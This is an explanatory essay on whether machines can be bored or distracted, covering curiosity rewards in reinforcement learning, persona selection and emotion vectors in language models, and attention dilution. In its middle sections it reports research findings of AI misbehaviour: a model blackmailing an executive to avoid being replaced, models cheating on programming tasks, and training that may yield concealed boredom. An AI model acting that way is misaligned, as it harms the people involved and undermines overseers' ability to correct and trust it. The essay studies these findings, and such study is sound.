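Copies also make it easier to return to a task. A person who has just put down the phone has to work out where she was, and may still be thinking about the call. A program can save its exact state and restore it. For an agent built on a language model, most of that state is the text in its context window. If a copy deals with the alert, the alert's text doesn't have to enter the original's context window. This helps because irrelevant text can make a language model less accurate.

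However, things can change while the saved machine is paused. If the copy edits a file during that time, the original resumes with outdated information about that file, and somebody or something has to tell the original what changed.

Simon raised a version of this problem in 1967 when he explained why he thought the nervous system is serial. If two components work in parallel and use each other's results, each must track how recent the other's results are. The more often they interact, the more precise their timing must be. He concluded that the system coordinating them would itself have to be serial. He says people can pat their heads while rubbing their stomachs only under the guidance of a supervising program.

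This conclusion matters little for copies with unrelated jobs, which hardly need to coordinate. It matters more if they share a robot arm or a bank account, because they need some way to decide whose action comes first. The arm and the account can have separate supervisors, so the whole machine doesn't need a single one. But adding processors can't free a machine from every limit on doing several things at once.

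The monitor also has to decide when to interrupt, which depends on what the original is doing. Suppose the monitor finds an alert that will waste 100 minutes unless someone acts on it now. If stopping the original would ruin 200 minutes of work, the monitor should let it finish. To judge this, the monitor needs a current account of the original's work. It can ask for one, but asking also interrupts the original briefly.

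### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, often credited with naming artificial intelligence, responded to Sloman and Croucher in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995). He wanted robots to have many features of human consciousness, because they would need to know a lot about their own minds, but he didn't want them to have human-like emotions. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011), he argues that human-level intelligence doesn't automatically produce such emotions, and that engineers could build them only through a separate effort.

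McCarthy bases this on his view of how emotions work. People reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of at the time, and may reach a conclusion they would have rejected if one more fact had come to mind. Emotions affect which ideas come to mind. Anger, for example, brings up thoughts about its target and ways to attack it. McCarthy suggests hormones do this by opening gates to whole classes of beliefs. He considers this a suitable design for simpler animals, from which we inherited it.

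A programmer could imitate the mechanism by giving a robot a numerical fear level that controls what enters its short-term memory. McCarthy advises against this. If a robot has to react to harmful people, he says, the reaction should be a goal that the robot ranks alongside its others. He uses "panic" to mean reacting directly to a perceived danger instead of rationally.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks interrupts require human emotions. The machine in the alert example needs only an estimate of the odds and consequences, and a way to stop its work. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, makes a similar argument about curiosity.

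McCarthy's advice has limits because ranking goals takes time, and a robot whose arm is about to hit someone may have to stop the arm first. By his definition, that would be a small, sensible panic. His claim about separate effort also applies less well to systems that learn than to programs whose designers write each mechanism by hand. Training might produce something like his emotional gates without anyone planning them.

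He also had a practical objection to emotional robots. If they were visibly sad, bored or angry, people, starting with children, would react to them as persons, and he thought human society was already complicated enough.

McCarthy also warns against a human trait that could turn useful interruptions into distraction. In people, a subgoal can become independent of the larger goal it once served. For example, someone may learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents, then keep those ideas for their own sake. A machine that checks alerts to protect its work could similarly come to value clearing alerts for its own sake. It might then neglect the records to look for more alerts, even when it had plenty of processing power and nothing was urgent.

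## What happens when boredom is built into a learning machine?

Engineers have been building a simple form of boredom into learning machines since the early 1990s. Most of these machines use reinforcement learning, so they learn to repeat actions that have brought high rewards.

This works badly when rewards are rare. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms. It started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It never reached the goal in any trial, so it never received any sign that one action was better than another.

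The researchers also tried adding an intrinsic reward, a training signal computed from the learner's own predictions or learning rather than from success at an outside task. This agent received extra reward whenever it failed to predict what it would see next. Familiar rooms soon yielded very little of this reward, so the agent got more by going elsewhere, and it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

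### Schmidhuber's bored controller

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had the idea long before, in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). His proposed system has two main parts: a world model that predicts what the system will observe after each action, and a controller that chooses the actions. The controller gets a reward when the world model is wrong, so it favors actions whose results the model can't yet predict. As the model learns to predict those results, its errors shrink and so does the reward. The controller then gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and turns to something else.

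This boredom has no component of its own. It is a reward running out, and any sensible reinforcement learning algorithm will respond to that.

The design has a flaw, which Schmidhuber described in a second paper the same year. Some things are random, and a world model will go on making errors about them however long it studies them. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore proposed to reward the controller for improvements in the model. The two rewards are

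error reward = error before

progress reward = error before − error after

where "before" and "after" refer to the model's error about a place before and after it learns from a visit. Engineers call the difference learning progress. Suppose a learner can go to a room it has mastered, a screen of random noise or a puzzle it can learn:

| Place | Error before | Error after | Error reward | Progress reward |
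|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learnable puzzle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With the error reward, the learner goes to the noise and stays there, because the noise gives a reward of 1 on every visit. The learner goes to the puzzle instead under the progress reward, because the noise then gives no more reward than the mastered room.

The learner won't stay with the puzzle for ever. If each visit removes three eighths of the remaining error, a second visit would reduce the error from 0.5 to about 0.31 and earn a reward of only 0.19. If another puzzle offers 0.2, the learner will switch to it with more than half of its original error on the first puzzle remaining. A machine motivated only by learning progress explores well, but it can't be relied on to finish anything.

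The learner also has to guess where it will make progress before it goes there. Schmidhuber's system had an extra module that learned how reliable the world model was in each situation, and the controller's reward depended on changes in that estimate. He reported a test in an artificial world with 100 states, which reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error about the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The agent found the states where it could still learn and concentrated on them, though the world was tiny and random exploration is easy to beat.

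### The noisy television

The error reward is flawed but simple to compute, and Burda and colleagues tested how well agents could learn from it alone. They used 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, and gave the agents no reward for playing well. In 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the agents encoded the screen, they still scored higher than an agent that acted at random.

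In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The wall forms more complicated patterns as it breaks, while losing the last life brings back the intact wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore learned to stay alive. The researchers write that death, for such an agent, is "to be avoided only if it is boring". When both sides in a game of Pong were trained with error rewards, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator.

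Burda and colleagues suspect that this works because game designers place new sights where they want players to go. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, some curious agents did worse than an agent that acted at random.

They then added a television to the nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. An agent that kept changing the channel could always get a picture it hadn't predicted. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents came to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

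The pictures had nothing to do with the goal, yet they drew the agent away from it, so this agent was distractible. The cause was the same reward that had served as a cure for monotony and got it out of the first room.

This can happen without true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent will also keep making errors if its model is too small, its learning algorithm is poor or it can see only part of what is going on. A page of encrypted text follows strict rules, but a learner that can't discover them will predict the text no better than it would predict static.

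One attempted fix was to make the agent ignore anything it can't influence. The agent learns to work out which action it took from what it saw before and after, so it tends to keep only the details that its actions affect. This should deal with a television that flickers by itself, but it fails when the agent holds the remote control, because then its actions change the picture. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this weakness led researchers to try another bonus, random network distillation.

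In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues pass each observation through a neural network with fixed random settings. A second network tries to predict the output, and the agent gets more reward the worse the prediction is. The same observation always produces the same output, so the second network can learn to predict it, and the agent stops being rewarded for familiar observations. As far as the researchers knew, theirs was the first agent to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, without using demonstrations or the game's internal state.

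*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration around a noisy television an open problem, and again proposes rewarding improvement in the model, more than thirty years after Schmidhuber did. The problem remains open partly because learning progress is hard to measure. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a network's error can stay level, or even rise, for a long time while useful changes take place inside it. If the puzzle's error stayed at 0.8 for twenty visits and then collapsed, the progress reward would be zero on all twenty, just as it is for noise, and the learner would probably have left by then. Rewarding progress keeps the learner away from the television but risks making it give up on difficult subjects too early.

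### The dark room

A learner penalized for its errors would have the opposite problem. Of the three places in the table, the mastered room would give it the smallest penalty, so it would never leave.

The free energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that organisms act to keep surprise low. Critics object that an animal that did this would find a dark room and stay there. Animals don't, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, takes as evidence that perception and action have purposes besides reducing surprise.

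Defenders usually answer that surprise depends on what the organism expects:

surprise = −log₂ (probability of the observation, according to the organism's model)

A long spell of darkness carries 6.6 bits of surprise for a person whose model gives it a probability of 0.01, but only 1 bit for another animal whose model gives it a probability of 0.5. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* mentions that bats might well expect to be in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that natural selection can supply such expectations, including an aversion to dehydration, which would soon drive an animal out of a dark room.

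A machine's expectations come from its designers and its training rather than from natural selection. A machine built or trained to expect darkness would stay in the dark.

Danckert and Elpidorou accept the usual answer that hunger makes an animal leave the room to eat, but they think the harder question is why a well-fed animal plays or explores. Their proposed answer is boredom, which they think depends on both how much prediction error there is and how fast it is changing. A monotonous place has no error left to reduce, and a completely random one has plenty that never goes away, so each becomes boring if it lasts. Stimulating conversations and challenging games hold people's attention because error keeps falling.

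This is close to Schmidhuber's progress reward, and an agent driven by it would pick the puzzle from the table for the same reason. The agent would certainly leave the dark room. It's less clear that this saves the claim that organisms only minimise surprise, because an agent that wants to go on reducing errors has to keep finding new ones, and a pure minimiser would avoid them.

Danckert and Elpidorou can reply that the organism expects to be engaged, so a lack of engagement is a kind of prediction error. But then their solution resembles the usual answer, with engagement replacing water as the thing expected. The agent leaves the room because it has this expectation, and would otherwise have no reason to. The proposal explains how boredom could get an agent to leave, but leaves open whether every intelligent agent must have it. Danckert and Elpidorou also see a trade-off for robots, since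 bored ones would be "less efficient workers, but more independent learners".

### Curiosity rewards for language models

Recent work has brought these rewards to language models. Developers often use reinforcement learning in post-training, and a model that always tries the same approach to a problem may miss a better one. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for surprising answers, measuring surprise by how improbable the words were under the model's own predictions.

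A model can easily exploit this bonus by writing improbable nonsense. Like the agent with the remote control, it then earns reward from noise it produces itself. *CDE* therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward for the answer and reduces it as training goes on.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, don't think this counts as curiosity, because the bonus depends on the model's own words and not on how anything outside it responds. They argue that current language model agents mostly explore by chance. For example, an agent studying a new material might generate many hypotheses and test them in no particular order. A curious agent would predict the result of each experiment under each hypothesis, then run the experiment it expected to learn most from. It would also keep what it learned after the observations left its context window.

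Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, and its definition unsurprisingly follows his tradition. The paper reports no experiments, and someone could reasonably use the word more loosely. But it suggests a useful test, in which the agent chooses between two actions that are about equally good for its task, one of them more informative. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when someone removes the curiosity signal.

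Amayuelas and colleagues think a few systems come close. One is *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), which used a small language model to predict what would happen in a text game where water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed young animals. The same kind of model also wrote hypotheses about the game's rules, which were added to the predictor's prompt. A separate network chose the actions and was rewarded only for the predictor's errors or the predictor's progress. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, rewarding errors worked best, and rewarding progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. Any boredom in this system belonged to the network that chose the actions, which had just two hidden layers of 64 units, and not to the language models, which only made predictions and wrote hypotheses.

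### Surprise against progress in three worlds

Measuring learning progress normally requires retraining the world model after each observation, which is slow and takes a lot of computation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, examines whether in-context learning could replace this retraining. In-context learning is the change in a model's predictions as it reads more material, without any change to the network itself.

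They first trained a predictor, a small network of the type used in language models, on records of random actions in many versions of a simulated world. They then froze the predictor and trained separate policies to choose actions in new versions of that world. Some policies got a reward for surprise, which was higher when the predictor had assigned a lower probability to an observation. Others got one of two progress rewards. One measures how much better the predictor would do on an observation if it had already seen the same action produce it. The other hides an observation from the predictor and measures how much worse it then predicts the rest of the episode.

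Elmoznino and colleagues prove that surprise has two parts:

average surprise = information gained about the world + noise

An observation can be surprising without being informative. Each toss of a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise but gives no information about future tosses. A face-down card that is equally likely to be red or black also carries 1 bit of surprise the first time someone looks at it, but that whole bit is information about the card, and later looks carry no surprise. After ten tosses and ten looks, the coin has produced 10 bits of surprise and the card 1. A policy rewarded for surprise will therefore prefer the coin, even though it can learn only from the card.

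In one of the three test worlds, a policy took readings of an unknown function at points on a square. Some tiles of the square gave much noisier readings than others, in a checkerboard pattern that stayed the same from one episode to the next, so a good policy would learn to avoid the noisy tiles. The policy rewarded for surprise sought them out instead and did significantly worse than one that picked points at random. Its reward rose during training while the quality of its data fell. The policies with progress rewards did as well as one trained directly on the final test.

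The other worlds were games, each with a clean version and a noisy one. In Mastermind, the policy had to work out a secret code of coloured pegs from the score given to each guess. In Alchemy, it combined stones with potions to discover the rules by which stones change. Without noise, the surprise reward worked well in both games and was nearly optimal in Mastermind. In the noisy version of Mastermind, the game replaced any guessed peg of one colour, picked for each episode, with a random peg before scoring the guess. In noisy Alchemy, one type of stone turned into a random stone. With noise, the surprise reward produced policies worse than random play in both games, while the progress rewards still worked well.

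This is good evidence that the choice of reward determines whether a curious learner is distractible, since only the reward differed between the policies in each world. It is more limited evidence about whether the method would work elsewhere, because in all three worlds the result of an action depends only on the hidden facts and the action, not on what the agent did before. Most agents change their surroundings as they act. Someone walking down a corridor can predict her next position from her present one without learning anything new about the building, and she would earn the reward that hides observations for that prediction too. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, in general, no reward of this kind can give an unbiased measure of the information gained over an episode of limited length.

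Their predictors were also purpose-built. Large general-purpose language models are often poorly calibrated, so a policy that relied on one might count errors in the model's confidence as progress.

### How strong should it be?

An engineer who adds curiosity to an agent also decides how much to add. In a small test on five Atari games where points are rare, Burda and colleagues gave the game score a weight of 1 and the curiosity reward a weight of 0.01, and the agents improved in four. *CDE* fades its bonus out during training. A designer could also set the weight to zero, as was in effect the case for the agent that never got through the maze.

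The signal may even disappear once training ends. The Google policies learned to explore from their rewards, but a trained policy can explore a new world without further reward. It may look curious, and may leave a place where it has nothing left to learn, without continuously measuring how engaged it is. By the functional definition, whether it is bored then depends on what happens inside the network, which we can't tell from the rewards used to train it.

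So engineers can build boredom's function into a machine and adjust its strength and triggers. These examples don't show whether boredom can arise without being designed, because in each machine that got bored, someone had put the boredom into the reward. The maze agent without an intrinsic reward shows that reinforcement learning doesn't produce boredom automatically, but one small agent in one maze can't show that it never will.

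One policy in the Google study was trained directly on the final test, with no curiosity reward. In the checkerboard world, it too learned to take informative readings, because its score depended on what those readings revealed. Like Yudkowsky's ideal agent, it explored as a means to something else. Nobody checked whether it had an internal state that builds up during a dull stretch and pushes the policy elsewhere, and it could have done just as well without one.

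## How could a machine come to have human traits?

The curious agents got bored because engineers gave them rewards that ran out. A machine could also become bored or distractible without anyone planning it. It might inherit the trait from a copied brain, pick it up from human writing, learn it because training happened to reward it, or develop it because it faces the same limits as people. The triggers and cures would depend on how the machine acquired the trait.

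### Four routes

If someone scanned the clerk's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, which nobody has yet done with a human brain, an accurate copy would find the records as dull as she does and be as easily distracted by conversation in the corridor. It would also miss more errors as its shift went on. The detection rate of Mackworth's observers fell fastest in the first half hour, so the copy's owner could save it while it was fresh and restore that version every half hour. Each restored copy would be as alert as the first and wouldn't remember the earlier shifts. Boredom might be harder to remove this way, since some jobs are boring within minutes.

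A language model learns from what people have written, so it should pick up human traits to the extent that people put them into words. People write a great deal about boring jobs but much less about the records they missed, because they don't know they missed them. Imitation is therefore more reason to expect a model to complain about dull work, and perhaps try to get out of it, than to become gradually less accurate. A model that imitates people should also treat whatever they call dull as dull, even if the material is new to it.

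Reward can produce a trait whether or not people have it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that networks have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, with no human games to copy. Such networks also had no human writing from which to learn boredom with the game. A model rewarded for finishing quickly may learn to abandon long jobs, and one rewarded for answering every message may learn to drop its work each time a message arrives.

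Shared limits can also make unrelated things alike. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move through water. Similarly, a machine that has to find its own tasks may need something like boredom, and a machine that receives urgent alerts has to be interruptible. A trait that arises this way should fade when the limit is removed, for example when a second processor takes over the alerts.

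### From predicting text to playing a part

The imitation route begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict how a text continues. Many of these texts are about people. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. The model the researchers tried had David write a lukewarm reference. Similarly, a model that can continue a night guard's diary needs to represent what boredom makes people do, such as check the clock or wander off.

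A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. A developer can turn it into a simple assistant by giving it the start of a conversation between a user and a helpful AI, because the most likely continuation is what a helpful AI would say. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) described this as role play and compared the model to an improvising performer, drawing on all the characters in its training text and working out the part as the conversation goes along. A user can push the model into a different part, and some early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot got declarations of love and threats of blackmail.

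Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and were unsure how well the idea would apply after further training. Marks and colleagues argue that it largely still applies. In their account, post-training selects and refines one persona, the character whose words and conduct the model produces, and each training example is evidence about what that character is like.

A made-up case shows how this could work for boredom. Suppose a base model is undecided between three characters for its assistant. There is a 60 per cent chance that the assistant is a grumbler, who complains about half of all dull tasks, a 30 per cent chance that it never gets bored, and a 10 per cent chance that it gets bored but hides it. The developer trains the model on examples in which the assistant does a dull task without complaint. After each one,

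new weight of a character = old weight × chance that this character would not complain

After five examples, the grumbler's weight is 0.6 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.02, while the others still have weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives probabilities of about 4 per cent for the grumbler, 72 per cent for the tireless assistant and 24 per cent for the one that hides its boredom. The training has almost eliminated complaints but more than doubled the probability of concealed boredom, because silence fits both of the other characters equally well.

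Marks and colleagues similarly worry that if an assistant is trained to deny that it has moral status, the model might infer that the assistant is lying. They also think the claim that post-training only updates probabilities is somewhat too strong, because post-trained models contain a few internal features that their base models lack.

Some of the best evidence for persona selection comes from side effects of training. When researchers train a model to put security flaws into code that users asked for in good faith, it may start to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for flawed code. The code is the same, but it suggests a malicious author only when the user didn't ask for the flaws. By this reasoning, a model trained on hurried, careless work might resemble a bored employee in other ways too.

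Models also describe themselves as people. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and promised to deliver a customer's goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Rewarding the model for playing well is unlikely to have taught it to express panic, so it probably learned to do so from human writing.

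However, some behavior that looks like boredom doesn't come from a character. When asked to repeat a word such as "company" over and over, some models eventually start producing unrelated text. Marks and colleagues think that the persona breaks down and the model goes back to generating text like its pretraining data.

They are also unsure whether the persona accounts for all of an assistant's behaviour. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention, even though none of the characters aimed to do that. A model rewarded for short sessions could learn to end dull jobs early while playing a contented assistant.

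### Emotion concepts inside a model

If a model can play a bored character, something inside it should represent boredom. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also work at Anthropic, and two of them, Lindsey and Olah, co-wrote the persona paper, so the two papers aren't independent.

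They began with 171 words for emotions, including "bored", "restless" and "tired". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word or a direct synonym. When a model reads a story, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these over the stories for each emotion and calculated

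emotion vector = average for this emotion − average across all the emotions

They then removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text, which left a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the model is representing the emotion.

The vectors respond to more than particular words. In one check, a user reported taking 1,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and feeling great. When the researchers changed one digit, raising the dose to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active.

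When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups by similarity, "bored" was in the same group as "tired", "listless", "restless", "indifferent" and "worn out". In Agrawal and colleagues' theory, boredom and fatigue have different functions, but people often write about them together, and the model probably learned the association from that writing.

The researchers also asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Help with tedious, repetitive tasks such as data entry scored 1404, and work on "something you find genuinely boring" scored 1159. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing the data entry would be

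1 / (1 + 10^(−245/400)) ≈ 0.80

The model rated boring work low, as most people would. The base model was more willing to do harmful things, but its preferences were otherwise broadly similar, which suggests that the dislike of boring work came from pretraining. But these were choices between descriptions, made before any work was done. The description of boring work also produced one of the ten highest readings on the "blissful" vector, perhaps because it was worded like cheerful items such as "be genuinely surprised by something unexpected". A reading on one of these vectors is a poor guide to what the model would enjoy.

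Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the representations affect behaviour by adding emotion vectors to the model's activations while it worked, a technique called steering. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5 per cent of the activations' typical size.

In one test, an AI at a fictional company learns that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model, because the final version too often recognised the situation as a test. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Steering towards desperation at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 per cent, while steering towards calm or away from desperation reduced it to zero.

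In another test, the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. The model cheated in about 5 per cent of attempts when they steered it strongly against desperation, and in about 70 per cent when they steered it strongly towards desperation. In one example, the steered model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate.

Steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the effects didn't depend simply on whether the mood was good or bad. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but extreme anger made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which left it no secret to threaten to reveal. These results make it plausible that a boredom vector could also change what a model does. But the detailed experiments dealt with desperation, calm and a few other emotions, so they don't show that steering towards boredom would make a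 model abandon dull work.

Another difference is that a person's boredom can build over an afternoon, while the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words and can switch as soon as another character speaks. The researchers tried to build a detector for lasting moods, but on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. A model can still infer again from earlier text that its character should be bored, so it might behave consistently without a persistent mood.

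Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people feeling an emotion and driven by these representations. They decline to say whether it feels anything. They note that it has no heartbeat or hormones, and that it uses the same representations for the user, the assistant and any character in a story.

Other researchers have started to try the method on other models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applied it to three openly available models that process both text and images. Vectors built from stories tended to make emotion words more likely, though less clearly in one of the models. Vectors built from pictures also picked up irrelevant content. In one model, for example, the anger vector made words for a suit and for family members more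 likely. This test only measures which words the vectors make more likely, which is much weaker evidence than a change in the models' behaviour would be.

### Human-looking biases and stranger ones

Marks and colleagues report a bias that resembles wishful thinking, though they don't call it that. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 part of a message in which a user offered two tasks and said a coin flip would decide between them. Heads meant a simple probability problem, one of the model's favourite tasks, and tails meant calculating how best to poison a city's water supply. The text broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

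The bias persisted across 50 versions of the message, which used different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model had learned from the same human writing but usually gave heads and tails about equal chances, so the biased model can't simply have copied the bias from wishful authors. Training to avoid harmful requests may have caused it instead. Outside any conversation, the biased model also changes the subject when given the beginning of instructions for making anthrax. A trait can therefore look human even if reward did much to produce it.

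Other behaviour doesn't look human at all. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. In Sofroniew and colleagues' list of 64 activities, the favourite was openly admitting to being uncertain or possibly wrong. It scored 2885, well above the 2334 for being genuinely thanked for help. The researchers didn't ask people to rank the same activities, but it's hard to believe that most would choose the same favourite.

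Marks and colleagues explain blunders like the one about 3 + 5 by saying that the model is trying to portray a sensible assistant and doing it badly, just as a novelist who knows no physics may write an unconvincing physicist. That is reasonable, but it makes their account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour can count as evidence for it while strange behaviour can be explained as a bad performance. Experimenters can test the account only if they specify in advance which character the model should be playing.

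### An actor who leaves the theatre

A sceptic can say that when a language model produces the words of a bored character, those words are no evidence of what the model wants. An actor who plays a bored prisoner, after all, doesn't try to escape from the theatre. Shanahan and colleagues took roughly this view of self-preservation. They wrote that when a chatbot says it wants to survive, there is "no-one at home" with such a need.

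They illustrated the point with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can answer every question without having chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Its claim to be bored might be no more settled, and regenerating that reply might produce a claim to love checking dates.

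But Shanahan and colleagues also saw that this is little comfort once a model can act. If it has access to email or a bank account, what it does in character has real consequences. An agent that plays a bored clerk and stops at record 4,000 of 10,000 leaves the other 6,000 unchecked, whether or not it feels anything.

The steering experiments strengthen this reply, because changing a representation changed the model's conduct. Weakening the representation of desperation reduced blackmail from 22 per cent to zero, which suggests that the ordinary level of that representation had contributed to the unsteered model's choices. An imitated state can evidently affect behaviour in some of the ways a motive does.

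The objection is still partly right. A bored person who can't leave at once may spend the afternoon looking for a way out, but a representation that affects a model's next few sentences could make an agent quit or cut corners without giving it a lasting aim like that. To find out whether a model has such an aim, researchers would have to block the easy exit and see whether the model kept looking for others.

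### Telling the routes apart

Suppose the record-checking agent does start abandoning its work. Researchers could change one thing at a time and see whether it still does. For a language model, the three relevant routes predict roughly the following:

| Change | Imitation | Reward | Shared limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different persona | Quitting changes with the character | Little change | Little change |
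| Base model in place of the post-trained one | Quitting already present | Quitting weak or absent | Quitting present if the limit is |
| Longer input | Depends on how tedious a person would find it | Depends on which lengths training rewarded | Quitting increases as the limit tightens |
| Different reward in training | Quitting changes if the reward favours another character | Quitting follows the reward | Quitting remains while the limit does |

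The persona test is easy to get wrong. If the instructions describe a restless teenager who hates paperwork, an agent that quits may only be following them. A better test would compare characters whose descriptions don't mention boredom, such as a temp on a night shift and a retired stamp collector, and count the records each one checks.

A base model may not follow instructions, so researchers would have to present the job as a document for it to continue, such as a work log. They would need to give the post-trained model the same log, or the difference in format could explain the result. The coin experiment had both models continue the same text.

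Researchers need to vary the amount of text separately from the apparent length of the job. They could tell a fresh agent that it has already checked 9,000 records. A person would be tired of checking dates by then, so an agent that imitates people might quit early. An agent that has trouble with long inputs should work normally, because its context window is still almost empty. The opposite test would fill the context window with varied and interesting records.

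Boredom also needs to be distinguished from repetition. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a vector for pleasant and unpleasant states, built partly from passages about people absorbed in what they are doing, including a cook who has folded sixteen dumplings without counting. Folding dumplings is about as repetitive as checking dates. If a model's representation of boredom responded to both tasks, it would probably be tracking repetition. A representation that responded only to checking dates would be closer to what people mean by boredom.

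To test how reward shapes a model's traits, developers could train two copies of one base model on the same records, rewarding the first for speed and the second for finding every error. The first would probably learn to stop early. If it had learned only a useful habit, it should behave much as before on unrelated work. But if training had selected a different character, it might also become careless when writing letters or curt with users, without being rewarded for either.

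## Do language models get distracted?

Distractibility is easier to test in a language model than boredom. A researcher can add irrelevant material to a task and count the extra mistakes, without knowing anything about the model's internal states. These tests show that language models are distractible, though what distracts them, and how badly, varies a lot between models.

### How a transformer divides its attention

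Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks built around a mechanism called attention. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and has to combine information from several tokens to make sense of any one of them. In "The clerk put down the folder because it was heavy", for example, the model has to connect "it" with "folder".

The part that makes these connections is called an attention head. For each token, the head computes a query, which represents the information that token needs, a key, which represents the information it has to offer, and a value, which carries the information itself. All three are lists of numbers. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and gives a higher score to a better match. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

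weight of an item = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all items)

Finally, the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights.

This formula never gives any item a weight of exactly zero, so everything in the context window takes a share. One stray remark usually takes very little, but thousands of them can take most of the total. Suppose one relevant item scores 5 higher than each of n irrelevant ones. Its weight is

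e^5 / (e^5 + n)

where e^5 is about 148.

| Irrelevant items | Weight of the relevant item |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 |

With ten thousand irrelevant items, more than 98 per cent of the weight goes to things that don't matter.

An irrelevant item that looks relevant is much worse than an ordinary one. If one of the hundred irrelevant items scores as high as the relevant one, each of the two gets a weight of about 0.37, as much as 148 ordinary irrelevant items combined.

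Real models do much better than this single head, partly because they learn their scores in training. To keep the relevant item's weight steady, the gap between the scores only has to grow with the logarithm of n. A gap of 9.6 instead of 5 would restore that weight to 0.60 among ten thousand other items. Real models also have many heads arranged in many layers, so an early layer can mark what seems relevant and a later one can pick it out.

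The irrelevant information also partly cancels out. If the ten thousand irrelevant values are all the same size but point in random directions, their weighted sum is usually smaller than the relevant item's contribution, even though that item has a weight of only 0.015.

Small transformers show some evidence of this dilution. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained them on N-back, a standard memory test in which the model must judge whether the current item matches the one N places earlier. As N increased, the models spread their attention more widely. Gong and Zhang think this might explain why transformers have trouble with the test at higher N. They mainly analysed a model with a single attention head, so their result fits the illustration better than it does a commercial model.

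### One irrelevant sentence

In 2023, one irrelevant sentence could make a language model get a simple arithmetic problem wrong. For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems that language models could already solve and added a sentence to each that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The researchers added that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which leaves the answer at 24.

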